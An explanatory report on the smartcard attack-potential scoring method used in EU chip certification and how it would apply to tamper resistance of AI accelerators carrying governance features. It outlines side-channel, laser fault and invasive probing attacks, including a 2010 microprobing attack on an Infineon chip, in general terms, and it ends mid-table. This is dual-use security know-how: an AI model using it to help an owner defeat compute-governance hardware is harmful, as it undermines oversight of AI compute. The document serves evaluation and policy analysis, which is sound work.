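# Smartcard attack-rating methods and the tamper resistance of AI accelerators

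## Chip security evaluation and the construction of an AI accelerator

Smartcard chips are the small security processors in bank cards, passports and SIM cards. They hold secret keys, often in the possession of someone who might profit from extracting them. European certification bodies, test laboratories and chip makers share a method for rating how hard the keys are to extract. A laboratory attacks the chip, assigns points for the time, skill, equipment and other resources the attack takes, and adds them up. The total, called the attack potential, is higher for attacks that take more effort.

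AI accelerators are the processors that train and run large AI models. A current one has several hundred times the silicon area of a smartcard chip, draws several thousand times the power and costs tens of thousands of dollars. The smartcard attack-rating method was developed for much smaller devices and may not give meaningful results for accelerators. This now matters in practice because researchers have proposed building functions into accelerators that would meter or license their use, or report their location, and a chip's owner might want to break those functions.

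### Who does what in an evaluation

The method belongs to the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which independent laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. The standard derives from the US Department of Defense's "Orange Book", a Canadian standard, and ITSEC, which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom developed in the early 1990s. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016) describes the process from the perspective of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

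An evaluation starts with the developer, here the company that makes the chip or card, writing a security target, which sets out the security properties the developer claims for the product. Much of the text may come from a protection profile, a template that users have written for a class of products such as passports. The target of evaluation is the exact thing to which the claims apply. It can be a whole product, such as a finished passport, or only part of one, such as a bare security chip. A certificate for the bare chip does not cover software loaded onto it later.

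The developer then gives the evaluation laboratory its design documents, source code and samples of the product, so the laboratory sees far more than most real attackers would. The laboratory first searches the documents and code for weak points, then attacks the samples. It may also receive open samples, which are devices that have some protections turned off or can run test software. These save time, and the scoring has to account for that. The laboratory reports its findings in an evaluation technical report. A certification body, either a government agency or an accredited private firm, checks the report and issues the certificate.

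The developer, which wants its product to pass, pays the laboratory, and the certification body serves partly as a counterweight. In some countries the developer pays the certification body too, though France treats certification as a free public service, according to Lomne. Under *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the rating document from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the developer may challenge the laboratory's score before certification, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree, so the final score depends on argument as well as measurement.

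Common Criteria requirements on the evaluation fall into six classes. Five concern whether the design, tests, user guidance and development sites match the developer's claims. In the sixth, vulnerability assessment, the laboratory tries to break the product. This class contains one family of requirements, AVA_VAN, with levels from 1 to 5.

AVA_VAN.5, the top level, requires resistance to attackers with High attack potential. On the smartcard scale, a product fails if the laboratory finds a workable attack that scores below 31 points. ENISA expects testing at this level, once the vulnerability analysis is done, to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product that builds on an already certified chip. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons. Real attackers have no such time limit, so the laboratory often has to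 estimate from partial results how long a complete attack would take.

A certificate's label may not show which AVA_VAN level a product reached. The best-known label, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), runs from 1 to 7 and mostly reflects how thoroughly the developer designed and documented the product. Plain EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, and the plus sign in a smartcard chip's "EAL4+" may or may not stand for AVA_VAN.5. The EU's newer labels are even coarser, with "substantial" covering AVA_VAN.1 and 2 and "high" covering 3 to 5 (Viou, 2026). The certification body of atsec, a security evaluation company, can issue "high" certificates although its authorisation stops at AVA_VAN.4, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. Anyone concerned about expert physical attack therefore has to check that the certificate specifically lists AVA_VAN.5.

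### From an industry initiative to EU law

The general Common Criteria methodology has to serve every kind of IT product, and the smartcard industry found it too loose for chips that skilled people attack for money. CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, a meeting attached to a smartcard research conference, identifies one gap: it was unclear whether evaluations dealt with attacks close to the state of the art.

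The industry's response was the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI), which Merle, in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, describes as an informal group of chip and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The group wanted evaluations by different laboratories to give comparable results, and it wanted its own points table. Merle, then technical manager of an evaluation laboratory at the French research institute CEA-Leti, gives some of the reasons for the table: researchers used smartcards heavily to develop new attacks and defences, the state of the art moved very fast, and powerful attacks were not necessarily expensive. The last of these is a problem for any scheme that measures security by the attacker's costs. The group kept revising its factors as it gained experience.

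ISCI's work on attacks later came under the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), European certification bodies' shared guidance on how to apply the standard. The group took the name JHAS, for JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup. Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, now operates it. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* page describes an industry-led group of experts from certification bodies, other certification schemes, laboratories, developers and end users. Its director, Laurent di Russo, works for the chip maker STMicroelectronics. Some of the people who maintain the scale therefore work for companies whose products are rated on it. The group also includes certification bodies and customers who bear the losses when a card fails, which should limit how far anyone can distort the scale.

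The group's points table, the definitions behind it and a general outline of each type of attack are public. For detailed descriptions and examples of how to rate real attacks, ENISA refers readers to the certification bodies, since a detailed description comes close to instructions for carrying out the attack. Outsiders can therefore compute a score from the public rules, but they cannot compare it with the reference cases that laboratories use to keep their ratings consistent. This makes it harder for them to apply the method to an unfamiliar kind of chip.

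For years JHAS worked under SOG-IS, an agreement among European states to recognise one another's certificates. The EU has replaced SOG-IS with the EUCC, a single Common Criteria scheme for the Union. The European Commission adopted the scheme on 31 January 2024, and it has applied since February 2025. Certification remains voluntary. According to atsec, the older national schemes in the EU have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

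The EUCC adopted the rating method almost unchanged. ENISA's version 2 is closely based on version 3.2.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), but its legal status is different. In the EUCC, the method is a "state-of-the-art document", which becomes binding once the European Commission lists it in an annex to the scheme's regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) listed version 2 with effect from 29 December 2025. Version 2 applies to certifications that began on or after that date, while those already under way could continue under the earlier version. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page still listed version 2 as the applicable text in September 2026.

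Making these documents binding also makes them harder to update. In ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), a collection of interviews, the Commission legal officer Camille Dornier explains that any update to such a document must pass through the same procedure as an amendment to the regulation. This now applies even to a change in one row of the points table, and attack techniques will continue to develop during the procedure. A new industry association, the EUCC ISAC, has about 50 members and a mandate to draft and update the technical documents. A third amendment to the scheme was in preparation in late 2025.

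GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, also uses the JHAS method to rate attacks outside smartcard certification, and cites the EUCC document for it. But at the two highest AVA_VAN levels, the EUCC has special documents for only two technical domains: smartcards and similar devices, and "hardware devices with security boxes", such as payment terminals. The European Commission's recommended protection profiles range from passports and truck tachographs to a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, but none is for an AI accelerator.

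### Side channels, faults and invasive attacks

A chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and computing time vary slightly with the data it processes. In a side-channel attack, the attacker records these variations and uses them to work out a secret, usually without damaging the chip. In one common approach, the attacker tries different guesses for a small piece of the key, predicts how the chip's power use would vary if each guess were right, and compares the predictions with many recordings. The attacker keeps the guess that fits best and moves on to the next piece. In a profiled attack, the attacker first studies a copy of the chip whose secrets are known to learn how each value appears in the recordings, now often using machine learning. ENISA warns that profiled attacks can defeat protections that hold against unprofiled ones. The attacker doesn't need to recover the entire key from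 the recordings, since a computer search can fill in a missing part.

A chip works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock frequency and temperature. In fault injection, an attacker briefly pushes the chip outside those limits, or hits it with a pulse of energy such as laser light, to cause a useful error. The chip may skip an instruction, misread a value from memory or reverse the result of a check, and so accept something it should refuse. An attacker can also disturb an encryption and calculate the key from the difference between the faulty result and the correct one. Finding the right place and moment takes many attempts, because many disturbances do nothing or crash the chip, but after that a fault that works one time in a hundred may be enough. Security chips carry sensors for voltage, light and temperature to detect this interference, and attackers look for gaps in what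 the sensors cover.

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip and works on the circuit itself. Etching chemicals remove material, and a focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, can sever a wire inside the silicon or add a new one. The attacker can then read internal signals, force them to a chosen value or, with some types of memory, read the stored bits directly. Software protections often make no difference against these attacks. Disconnecting a sensor can also make a later fault or side-channel attack easier. The attack families overlap, since a laser fault attack also requires opening the package but leaves the wiring intact.

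### An accelerator package from the outside in

A smartcard chip is one small piece of silicon, or die. According to Lomne, it usually contains a processor, some memory, circuits for cryptography, security sensors and a secure bootloader, the program that checks the chip's software at start-up. Nearly every part of the chip serves security or is close to a part that does. An AI accelerator contains many dies, and almost all of its area is for arithmetic and memory. Nvidia's B300, which reached customers in 2025, is a typical example.

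In a running server, the accelerator package sits under a cooling plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it, or under a large heatsink if it is air-cooled. Beneath that is a thin layer of heat-conducting material and, on some accelerators, a metal lid. On accelerators without a lid, the cooling plate presses on the silicon, and a stiff frame around the edge keeps the package from warping. An attacker can easily unscrew the plate, but the chip would then overheat almost at once at full load. Anyone who wants to measure or disturb a working accelerator from above must therefore cool it some other way or keep the load very light.

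The processor dies sit under the lid. The B300 has two, with 208 billion transistors between them, joined so that software can use them as a single processor. Each is close to 858 square millimetres, the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. AMD's MI355X, also a 2025 product, has eight smaller compute dies stacked on top of two larger ones that handle data traffic. Processor dies of this kind lie face down, so the transistors and their wiring are on the underside, against the rest of the package, and only the blank back of the silicon is visible from above.

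The B300 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Each stack consists of twelve memory dies on top of a base die, with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. The eight stacks together hold 288 gigabytes. Including the two processor dies, the package contains 106 dies.

The processor and memory need thousands of very fine connections between them, including 1,024 data lines for each memory stack in this generation. An ordinary circuit board cannot provide wiring that dense, so the dies sit on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries only wiring. In its current packages for Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC replaces the single sheet with small silicon bridges set in an organic layer. In both designs, traffic between processor and memory never reaches the circuit board, where an attacker could get at it most easily.

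Below the interposer is the substrate, a laminated board several centimetres across that spreads the fine connections out to a spacing the main circuit board can match. Regulators around the package convert a supply of many volts to less than one volt, and the power comes up through the substrate from below. At an illustrative 0.8 volts, 1,400 watts would mean 1,750 amperes, flowing through a very large number of contacts in parallel. ENISA notes that an attacker can measure a smartcard's power use with an oscilloscope and a resistor in series with the chip. A series resistor is impractical at 1,750 amperes, so an attacker has to pick up the signal in some other way.

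Nvidia's 2026 generation, Rubin, keeps the layout of two large processor dies and eight memory stacks but uses newer memory. According to press reports, it draws around two kilowatts.

| | Smartcard chip | Nvidia B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum power | 0.3 W | 1,400 W |
| Processor silicon | a few mm², one die | about 1,600 mm², two dies |
| Wiring layers on the processor die | about 5 | about 15 |
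| Stacked memory | none | 8 stacks of 13 dies |
| Price | around a dollar | $30,000–40,000 |

Some of these figures are more certain than others. Nvidia publishes the B300's power. The smartcard's 0.3 watts is the maximum that the interface standard ISO/IEC 7816-3 allows for 5-volt cards, and many chips use far less. Nvidia does not publish the area of its dies, so 1,600 square millimetres is an estimate based on lithography's limit on die size. The layer counts and the smartcard price are rough typical values. The accelerator price is the range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for the B300's product family in March 2024, though buyers mostly buy complete systems.

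A developer seeking a security certificate for an AI accelerator would have to decide where the target of evaluation ends. It could include the whole package with its memory, or only a small security processor on the die. A narrow boundary would make the evaluation manageable and closer to what smartcard laboratories already do, but it would leave out most of the silicon that a meter or a licence is supposed to control.

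### Governance features and the owner as attacker

A governance feature is a function built into a chip to meter, license, locate or report its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main ideas: trustworthy reports of how much computation an AI developer has used, checks on which accelerators are connected to one another, location checks to support export controls, and licences without which a chip would refuse to work. These features limit what the chip's owner can do, whereas most data-centre security protects the owner's property from other people. The owner therefore has the strongest reason to defeat them, and already has the chip, the building, the power supply, the technicians and probably several thousand identical chips to practise on. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues want protection against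 skilled and well-funded attackers, possibly including states.

A bank has to assume that someone will take its smartcards apart, and the rating method supposes that the attacker has obtained the devices and can study them without a time limit. Yet smartcard certificates also depend on assumptions about the card's surroundings. In Lomne's passport example, the security target assigns duties to the issuing country and to the terminals that read the document. The matching assumption for an accelerator would be a well-guarded data centre with honest staff, but a governance feature cannot rely on that when the data centre belongs to the suspect. *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a protective enclosure instead. If the aim is to verify past use, the enclosure could be tamper-evident, leaving visible signs of an attack. Restricting future use would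 require a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker gets to the keys.

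## The scoring table, worked on one laser attack in three packages

A laboratory that finds a workable attack on a chip scores it in two phases. Identification is the effort of working out the attack, building any test set-up, and showing that the attack succeeds. It ends with a script that someone else could follow step by step. Exploitation is the effort of using that script to repeat the attack on another device. ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack and has the whole script. It calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not share their methods, but the assumption is realistic for a company attacking its own accelerators.

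The laboratory scores six factors, five of them in both phases, and adds up all the points.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | under a day | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | under a week | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | under a month | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | over a month | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| | over four months (extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
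| | not practical | * | * | * |
| Expertise | layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | proficient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | expert | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | multiple expert | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the target | public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | sensitive | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | critical | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| | critical+ | 9 | * | * |
| | not practical | * | * | * |
| Access to samples | fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
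| | fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | more than 100 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | not practical | * | * | * |
| Extra access points for the package | low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | medium effort | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | high effort | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Equipment | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | specialized | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
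| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | public or not required | 0 | – | 0 |
| | restricted | 2 | – | 2 |
| | sensitive | 5 | – | 5 |
| | critical | 9 | – | 9 |
| | not practical (known secrets only) | * | – | * |

An asterisk means the attack would be of no practical use to an attacker. A single asterisk gives a High rating, whatever the other factors add up to. Otherwise the total falls into one of five bands, and the lowest-scoring attack the laboratory finds determines the product's band.

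| Total points | The product resists attackers with this attack potential | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | none |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

*prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms and other secure chips, uses the same pairing for the top two levels.

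### Time, skill and inside knowledge

For elapsed time, the laboratory estimates how long the easiest route would take an attacker. It has only about three person-months for all the attacks it tries, so it has to extrapolate longer times. For example, it might recover a few bytes of a key and calculate how long the rest would take. It may use the four-month row only if its measurements support such a calculation, and a lucky success or an expert's hunch is not enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to run tests beyond the planned work.

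Whether an attack takes too long to be practical depends on what the attacker gets from it. In one ENISA example, a card holds only its own key and the online system blocks that key within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. In another, the card holds a key for the whole system, and a year's work may be worthwhile. Where a laboratory needs a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards.

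A new kind of attack also earns points for the time and skill that went into developing it, but only until the certification body decides that the attack is mature. A chip's score can therefore fall without any change to the chip. In the Joint Interpretation Library's version 3.2.1, which the EU text is based on, JHAS then harmonises the maturity date across countries.

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust it in the ways a tool's manual describes. An expert can build an attack from a newly published paper, adapt a known attack to an unfamiliar chip, or operate machines that take more than a manual to learn, such as a focused ion beam. "Multiple expert" is for attacks that need experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. The number of people doesn't affect the score, so ten laser specialists score the same as one.

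The score for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information the attacker needs. Restricted information is shared with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and sensitive information stays within particular teams. Critical+ information is known to only a few individuals, and an outsider can usually see it only on the developer's premises. Attacks rarely score points for knowledge in the exploitation phase, because the script normally contains whatever the second attacker needs to know.

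One rule about scripts can sharply lower an attack's score. If the first attack reveals a master key that every device shares, the exploitation phase adds no points because the script already contains the key.

### Samples, tools and open samples

An attacker may need several samples because some die during preparation, because the attack works only on some of them, or because it needs data from more than one. The table counts these devices. It also has an upper limit, beyond which the attack is "not practical", and the limit depends on *n*, the number of units the developer expects to make:

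- For identification, the limit is 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower.
- For exploitation, it is 500 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower.

Laboratories round the results down. For a product with 20,000 units, ENISA gives limits of 1,025 and 248 samples, which fits a base-10 logarithm. Once production passes about 54,000 units, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

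Equipment is rated mainly by the purchase price of each tool, new or refurbished. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialized, and more expensive ones are bespoke. Standard tools include a set-up for disturbing the supply voltage, a simple oscilloscope and, in ENISA's list, a high-end GPU card. A laser workstation is specialized, and so is a microprobing station, which touches fine needles to a chip's wiring. High-end focused ion beams and electron microscopes are bespoke, although a laboratory may reconsider that rating if an attacker could rent one. An attack is scored on its highest equipment category, with small additions if it needs clearly different kinds of expensive equipment. ENISA expects any attack that uses bespoke equipment to score Moderate or above.

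When a laboratory uses open samples, which are devices with some protections turned off, it calculates two scores. The first rates the attack as the laboratory carried it out and adds points for how hard an open sample would be to obtain. The second estimates the score for an attacker who has only ordinary devices. The lower total normally counts.

Suppose a laboratory uses a restricted open sample and completes identification within a month on a handful of devices. That makes 3 points for time, none for samples and 2 for the open sample, or 5 in all. It estimates that an attacker without the open sample would need more than a month and 20 devices, for 5 + 1 = 6 points. If the other factors are equal, the 5 counts. With a critical open sample the first sum would be 3 + 9 = 12, and the 6 would count instead. (These numbers are an illustration.)

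One exception favours the developer. An attack rates as not practical, which means High, if it would be impractical without the open sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the function in question on a device in the field. This could excuse a chip from many profiled side-channel attacks, where the attacker needs a copy with known secrets to learn from. ENISA therefore makes the developer check for "sibling products", devices on the market that share the relevant features but have fewer protections. If an accelerator shared its security processor with a consumer graphics card, an attacker might practise on the much cheaper card.

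### The laser attack, line by line

ENISA works through the same attack on three hypothetical packages, changing nothing else. The attacker uses a laser to make a vulnerable chip skip an authentication check.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Bare die | Package-on-package | Chip-on-chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: under a month, then under a week | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Expertise: proficient | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
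| Knowledge: public | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples: fewer than 10 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Package preparation | 0 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 2 + 4 |
| Equipment: specialized | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples: not required | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotals | 8 + 10 | 9 + 12 | 10 + 14 |
| **Total** | **18, Basic** | **21, Enhanced-Basic** | **24, Enhanced-Basic** |

On the bare die, the first attacker needs between one week and one month to set up the laser and find where and when to fire it. The second attacker gets the location and timing from the script and finishes within a week. Neither needs to innovate or use non-public information, and a standard laser workstation is enough. Opening the package poses no risk to the chip, so it adds no points.

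In the package-on-package version, the same chip lies between two small carrier boards with resin in the gaps, and a second package sits on top. The attacker has to remove the top package, which the chip can run without, then make an opening in the upper board and expose the silicon without damaging it. The attacker will probably destroy some samples, though fewer than ten. ENISA rates this as medium effort, which adds 3 points.

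The chip-on-chip version is harder to attack because the target depends on another chip, glued to it and joined by fine, fast connections. Separating the two without damage is extremely difficult, and the attacker must then reconnect them through an interface board for the target to run. ENISA expects the attacker to destroy many samples but enters "fewer than 10". The high-effort rating adds 6 points, the most that any package can add.

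That leaves the chip 7 points short of High. The package can add at most 6 points because its rating replaces all other points for the same work, so a laboratory may not also count the time, skill or tools spent on opening it. ENISA defines high effort as work for multiple experts with rare bespoke tools. If the rules allowed a laboratory to enter those two levels in the ordinary rows for both phases, expertise would rise by 9 points and equipment by 4, raising the bare die's score from 18 to 31, enough for High. The limit prevents a chip that is vulnerable to a routine laser attack from earning a High rating because its package is hard to open.

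The chip itself would have to be stronger to reach 31 within the rules. For example, the chip-on-chip package would reach it if each phase needed an expert, which would add 5 points, and the repeat attack took more than a week, which would add another 2.

At lower levels, the package could still change a chip's label even though the flaw stays the same. Going from 18 to 21 points raises the chip from AVA_VAN.2 to AVA_VAN.3, and from the EU's "substantial" label to "high", if no other attack scores lower. The European Commission lists the smartcard table for evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 and 5, so a real product at AVA_VAN.2 or 3 might be scored with a different table.

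Those are also the least reliable points in the table. ENISA says that methods for preparing packages, and for assessing the difficulty of doing so, are less mature than those for side-channel attacks or fault injection. Countries have not agreed which removal methods count as standard, so each laboratory settles the question with its certification body case by case.

An AI accelerator's package could score at either end of this scale. ENISA counts ordinary packages as low effort when the attacker can reach the chip from its more accessible side, which for a face-down die is usually the back. On accelerators without a lid, only the cooling plate covers that side, so the elaborate package might add no difficulty to a laser attack from the back. An attack that required separating the processor from its stacked memory would be much closer to the chip-on-chip case. Even then, ENISA tells laboratories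 to look first for ways around the dependency between the two, such as running the memory at a lower speed.

### Older versions and related scales

Version 2 is still the current text, and ENISA listed no newer draft in September 2026. According to ENISA, version 2 made two changes. It clarified who may see Critical+ information and added a reference to a new document on composite products.

Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) already had the same points for expertise and for every time band up to "over a month", and the same guide of three person-months. It lacked the four-month row and the annex on packages. The annex had appeared by June 2020, in version 3.1 of the Joint Interpretation Library's text. Future changes may come faster under a proposed EU reform that would end the reliance on implementing acts for updating certification schemes. Eurosmart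 (2026) welcomed the reform but asked that attack catalogues not be made public.

The general Common Criteria table, which is used for all IT products, gives more weight to the length of an attack than the smartcard table does. O'Donoghue (2026) compares the two in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. The general table has a single phase and gives up to 19 points for time, with the maximum for attacks that take more than six months. Its five factors total at most 57 points, so time can supply a third of the total. In the smartcard table, time can supply 16 of at most 82 points, or about a fifth. Instead of counting samples, the general table gives up to 10 points for a limited "window of opportunity" to attack the product. It gives no points for packages or open samples.

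Other schemes use the smartcard points but set lower pass marks. PSA Certified evaluates chips for connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. According to GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a chip must resist every attack rated up to 15 points for Level 2, up to 20 for Level 3 and up to 24 for Level 4. PSA's table leaves out open samples, the four-month row, the multiple-expert level and the package points. On this scale the bare-die chip, at 18, would pass Level 2 and fail Level 3. GlobalPlatform also certifies trusted execution environments, protected areas inside processors such as those in phones, and requires them to resist attacks below 21 points. A label that cites "the JHAS method" may therefore mean a pass mark of 16 points or 31.

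PSA Certified also specifies how to score an attack with several steps. A laboratory combines the steps within each factor before it looks up the points, because adding separate totals for each step would overstate the difficulty. For example, two steps of two days each still take less than a week, so together they earn the same points for time as either step alone.

O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, thinks the smartcard method handles multi-step attacks poorly. His example is a software attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm phone processor, in which the attacker had to find four separate vulnerabilities and make them work together. Each one scores 6 to 8 points for identification, with one expert, one device and standard equipment. Under the combination rule, the whole chain would score only 12 points (again an illustration): 5 for expertise, 1 for equipment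 and, if it took more than four months, 6 for time.

He also objects more broadly that people apply the method outside its intended uses because few accepted alternatives exist. Smartcards often share secret keys, so losing one key can endanger a whole class of devices. Larger processors more often have a unique key each. They also connect to networks, receive regular updates and face remote attacks, in which the number of destroyed samples matters little. An accelerator resembles these processors in most respects, but physical attacks become important again when it has a governance feature.

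### The table applied to a $30,000 chip

ENISA says that laboratories need to take the cost and availability of samples into account, but the points depend only on the number of samples. This hardly matters for smartcards, because nine cost about $9 and score zero. Nine B300 accelerators would also score zero, but they would cost $270,000 to $360,000. A microscope at the same price would count as bespoke equipment and score 5 points for identification and 6 for exploitation.

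Zero points for identification may be about right when the attacker already owns many accelerators. A company with 5,000 of them loses less than 0.2% by destroying nine in experiments. For a university group or a thief, the price is a serious obstacle, and the table understates how difficult the attack is for them. The price may also limit the evaluation, since a laboratory with only a few samples will be more reluctant to try anything that might destroy one.

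In the exploitation phase, the zero makes much less sense. Someone who attacks a bank card wants the secret inside and can throw the card away, but someone who attacks a governance feature usually wants a working accelerator. An attack that ruined eight accelerators for every one it unlocked would use nine samples and score no points for access. Yet each unlocked chip would cost the owner roughly $300,000 in hardware, so few owners would bother. The exception is an attack that destroys a chip but extracts a key that software elsewhere can use to sign false reports.

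The "not practical" limits have the same fault. For a chip made in the hundreds of thousands, an attacker could use up to 2,000 samples in identification before reaching the limit. That many accelerators would cost $60 million to $80 million.

It is also unclear what counts as equipment. An accelerator runs only in a server with suitable power and cooling, and a server with eight B300s costs well over €200,000. A laboratory that counted the server among the attacker's tools could call it bespoke, which would raise the bare-die laser attack from 18 points to 22. If the laboratory treated the server as the target's normal surroundings, the score would stay at 18. Both choices are defensible, so laboratories would have to agree on one to make their ratings comparable.

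A different problem is that the points for time stop rising after four months, so a five-month project and a two-year project both earn 6 for identification unless the laboratory declares the attack impractical. A short evaluation cannot measure the difference, and it may not matter for most smartcards. But an owner who could gain unrestricted use of thousands of accelerators might well pay a large team for two years.

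The usual figure of three to five years for "not practical" doesn't transfer easily to accelerators either, because it comes from how often cards are replaced. Nvidia's B300 and Rubin generations arrived about a year apart, but owners keep using older accelerators after a new generation appears. A limit for governance features would have to reflect how long unrestricted use of the chip remains valuable, which depends on the policy as well as the hardware.

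## Probing inside a certified smartcard chip

ENISA supplies every figure in its three-package example, so scoring that attack takes only arithmetic, but scores for real attacks are more open to dispute. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran a small company called Flylogic, described at the Black Hat security conference how he had read data from inside an Infineon SLE 66 chip. Infineon, a German manufacturer, sold chips from this family for identity cards, satellite-TV equipment and the Xbox 360, and sold a version as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that protects a PC's encryption keys.

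### What the certificate covered

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2008) certified seven SLE 66 models at EAL5 with AVA_VLA.4, the older name for the level now called AVA_VAN.5. Their hardware was therefore supposed to resist attackers with High attack potential. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, had already tested the hardware against expert physical tampering for a certificate issued in January 2007. The hardware had not changed since, so the laboratory reassessed those results and added some new attacks.

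The certificate covered the bare chip without its operating system or applications, but the chip's active shield, a mesh of wires that detects intrusion, partly depends on a check in software. BSI left it to the companies writing that software to implement the check correctly. For the TPM, Infineon announced a certificate at only the "moderate" level, according to Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM Security Chips Receive Global TCG and Common Criteria Certification*.

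It is also unclear whether Tarnovsky attacked one of the certified versions. LinuxSecurity's *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM chip* identifies the chip family as SLE 66CLX360PE, which is on BSI's list. But the certificate covers only a particular revision of the design, and the news reports don't mention a revision.

### Needles and an ion beam

Tarnovsky used microprobing, in which fine needles touch the wires inside a working chip. The usual target is the data bus, the wires that carry instructions and data between the memory and the processor. The SLE 66 encrypts its memories, but its processor core can only run decrypted instructions, so Tarnovsky looked for the stretch of the bus where the data was unencrypted.

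According to Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies each. He stripped them down layer by layer, photographed each layer with optical and electron microscopes, and stacked the pictures in Photoshop to plan a route into an intact chip. The first obstacle was the mesh, because the chip disables itself if the mesh's circuits break. Tarnovsky bridged those circuits, cut holes three micrometres wide and put a needle on the bus. He needed a focused ion beam for the bridging and cutting.

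He said he had extracted almost all the code from a TPM and could reach every key on the chip, though he still had questions about how it worked. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* reports that besides getting a needle onto the bus, he had to avoid traps in the chip's software.

Redmondmag and CBS News report that this took six months, while Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports about nine. Tarnovsky said it took so long mostly because he was learning as he went. With the method worked out, he could open another chip in six or seven hours. He told Wilson that electron-microscope time cost $350 an hour and that he had gone through many chips and needles, though he gave no number. He estimated that the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 commercially.

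Joerg Borchert, a vice president of Infineon's chip card and security division, replied that the company had known about this type of attack when it tested the chips. He said independent tests had found that the attack took too much skill to affect many users, and "you are just attacking one computer". According to Tarnovsky, Infineon first told him the attack was impossible, then stopped responding when he sent a video and code. In June 2010 Infineon presented a new family, the SLE 78, which it must have begun designing well before Tarnovsky's talk. These chips keep data encrypted even while the processor computes with it, so no stretch of the bus carries readable data.

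Borchert's argument is reasonable for a stolen laptop but weaker for a company that wants to remove a governance feature from its 5,000 accelerators. Repeating the attack would take seven hours per chip at $350 an hour, or $2,450, which is less than a tenth of the accelerator's price. Attacking the whole fleet would take 35,000 hours, or four years on one machine running day and night, and cost about $12 million. These estimates use 2010 prices for a much simpler chip and assume that every accelerator survives. Still, the cost of repeating an invasive attack would not by itself protect a fleet worth at least $150 million.

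### Scoring the needle

In *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*, presented on behalf of JHAS, Schröder describes a simpler probing attack on a hypothetical chip with no countermeasures. An expert needs less than a month to work out the attack, and someone less skilled can repeat it within a week. Both use specialized equipment, and the expert needs some restricted knowledge of the chip's commands. The attack scores 23 points, and the current table gives the same total.

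The table below sets this example beside two possible scores for Tarnovsky's attack. Both are illustrations.

| Points (identification + exploitation) | Schröder's example | Tarnovsky, low estimate | Tarnovsky, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 |
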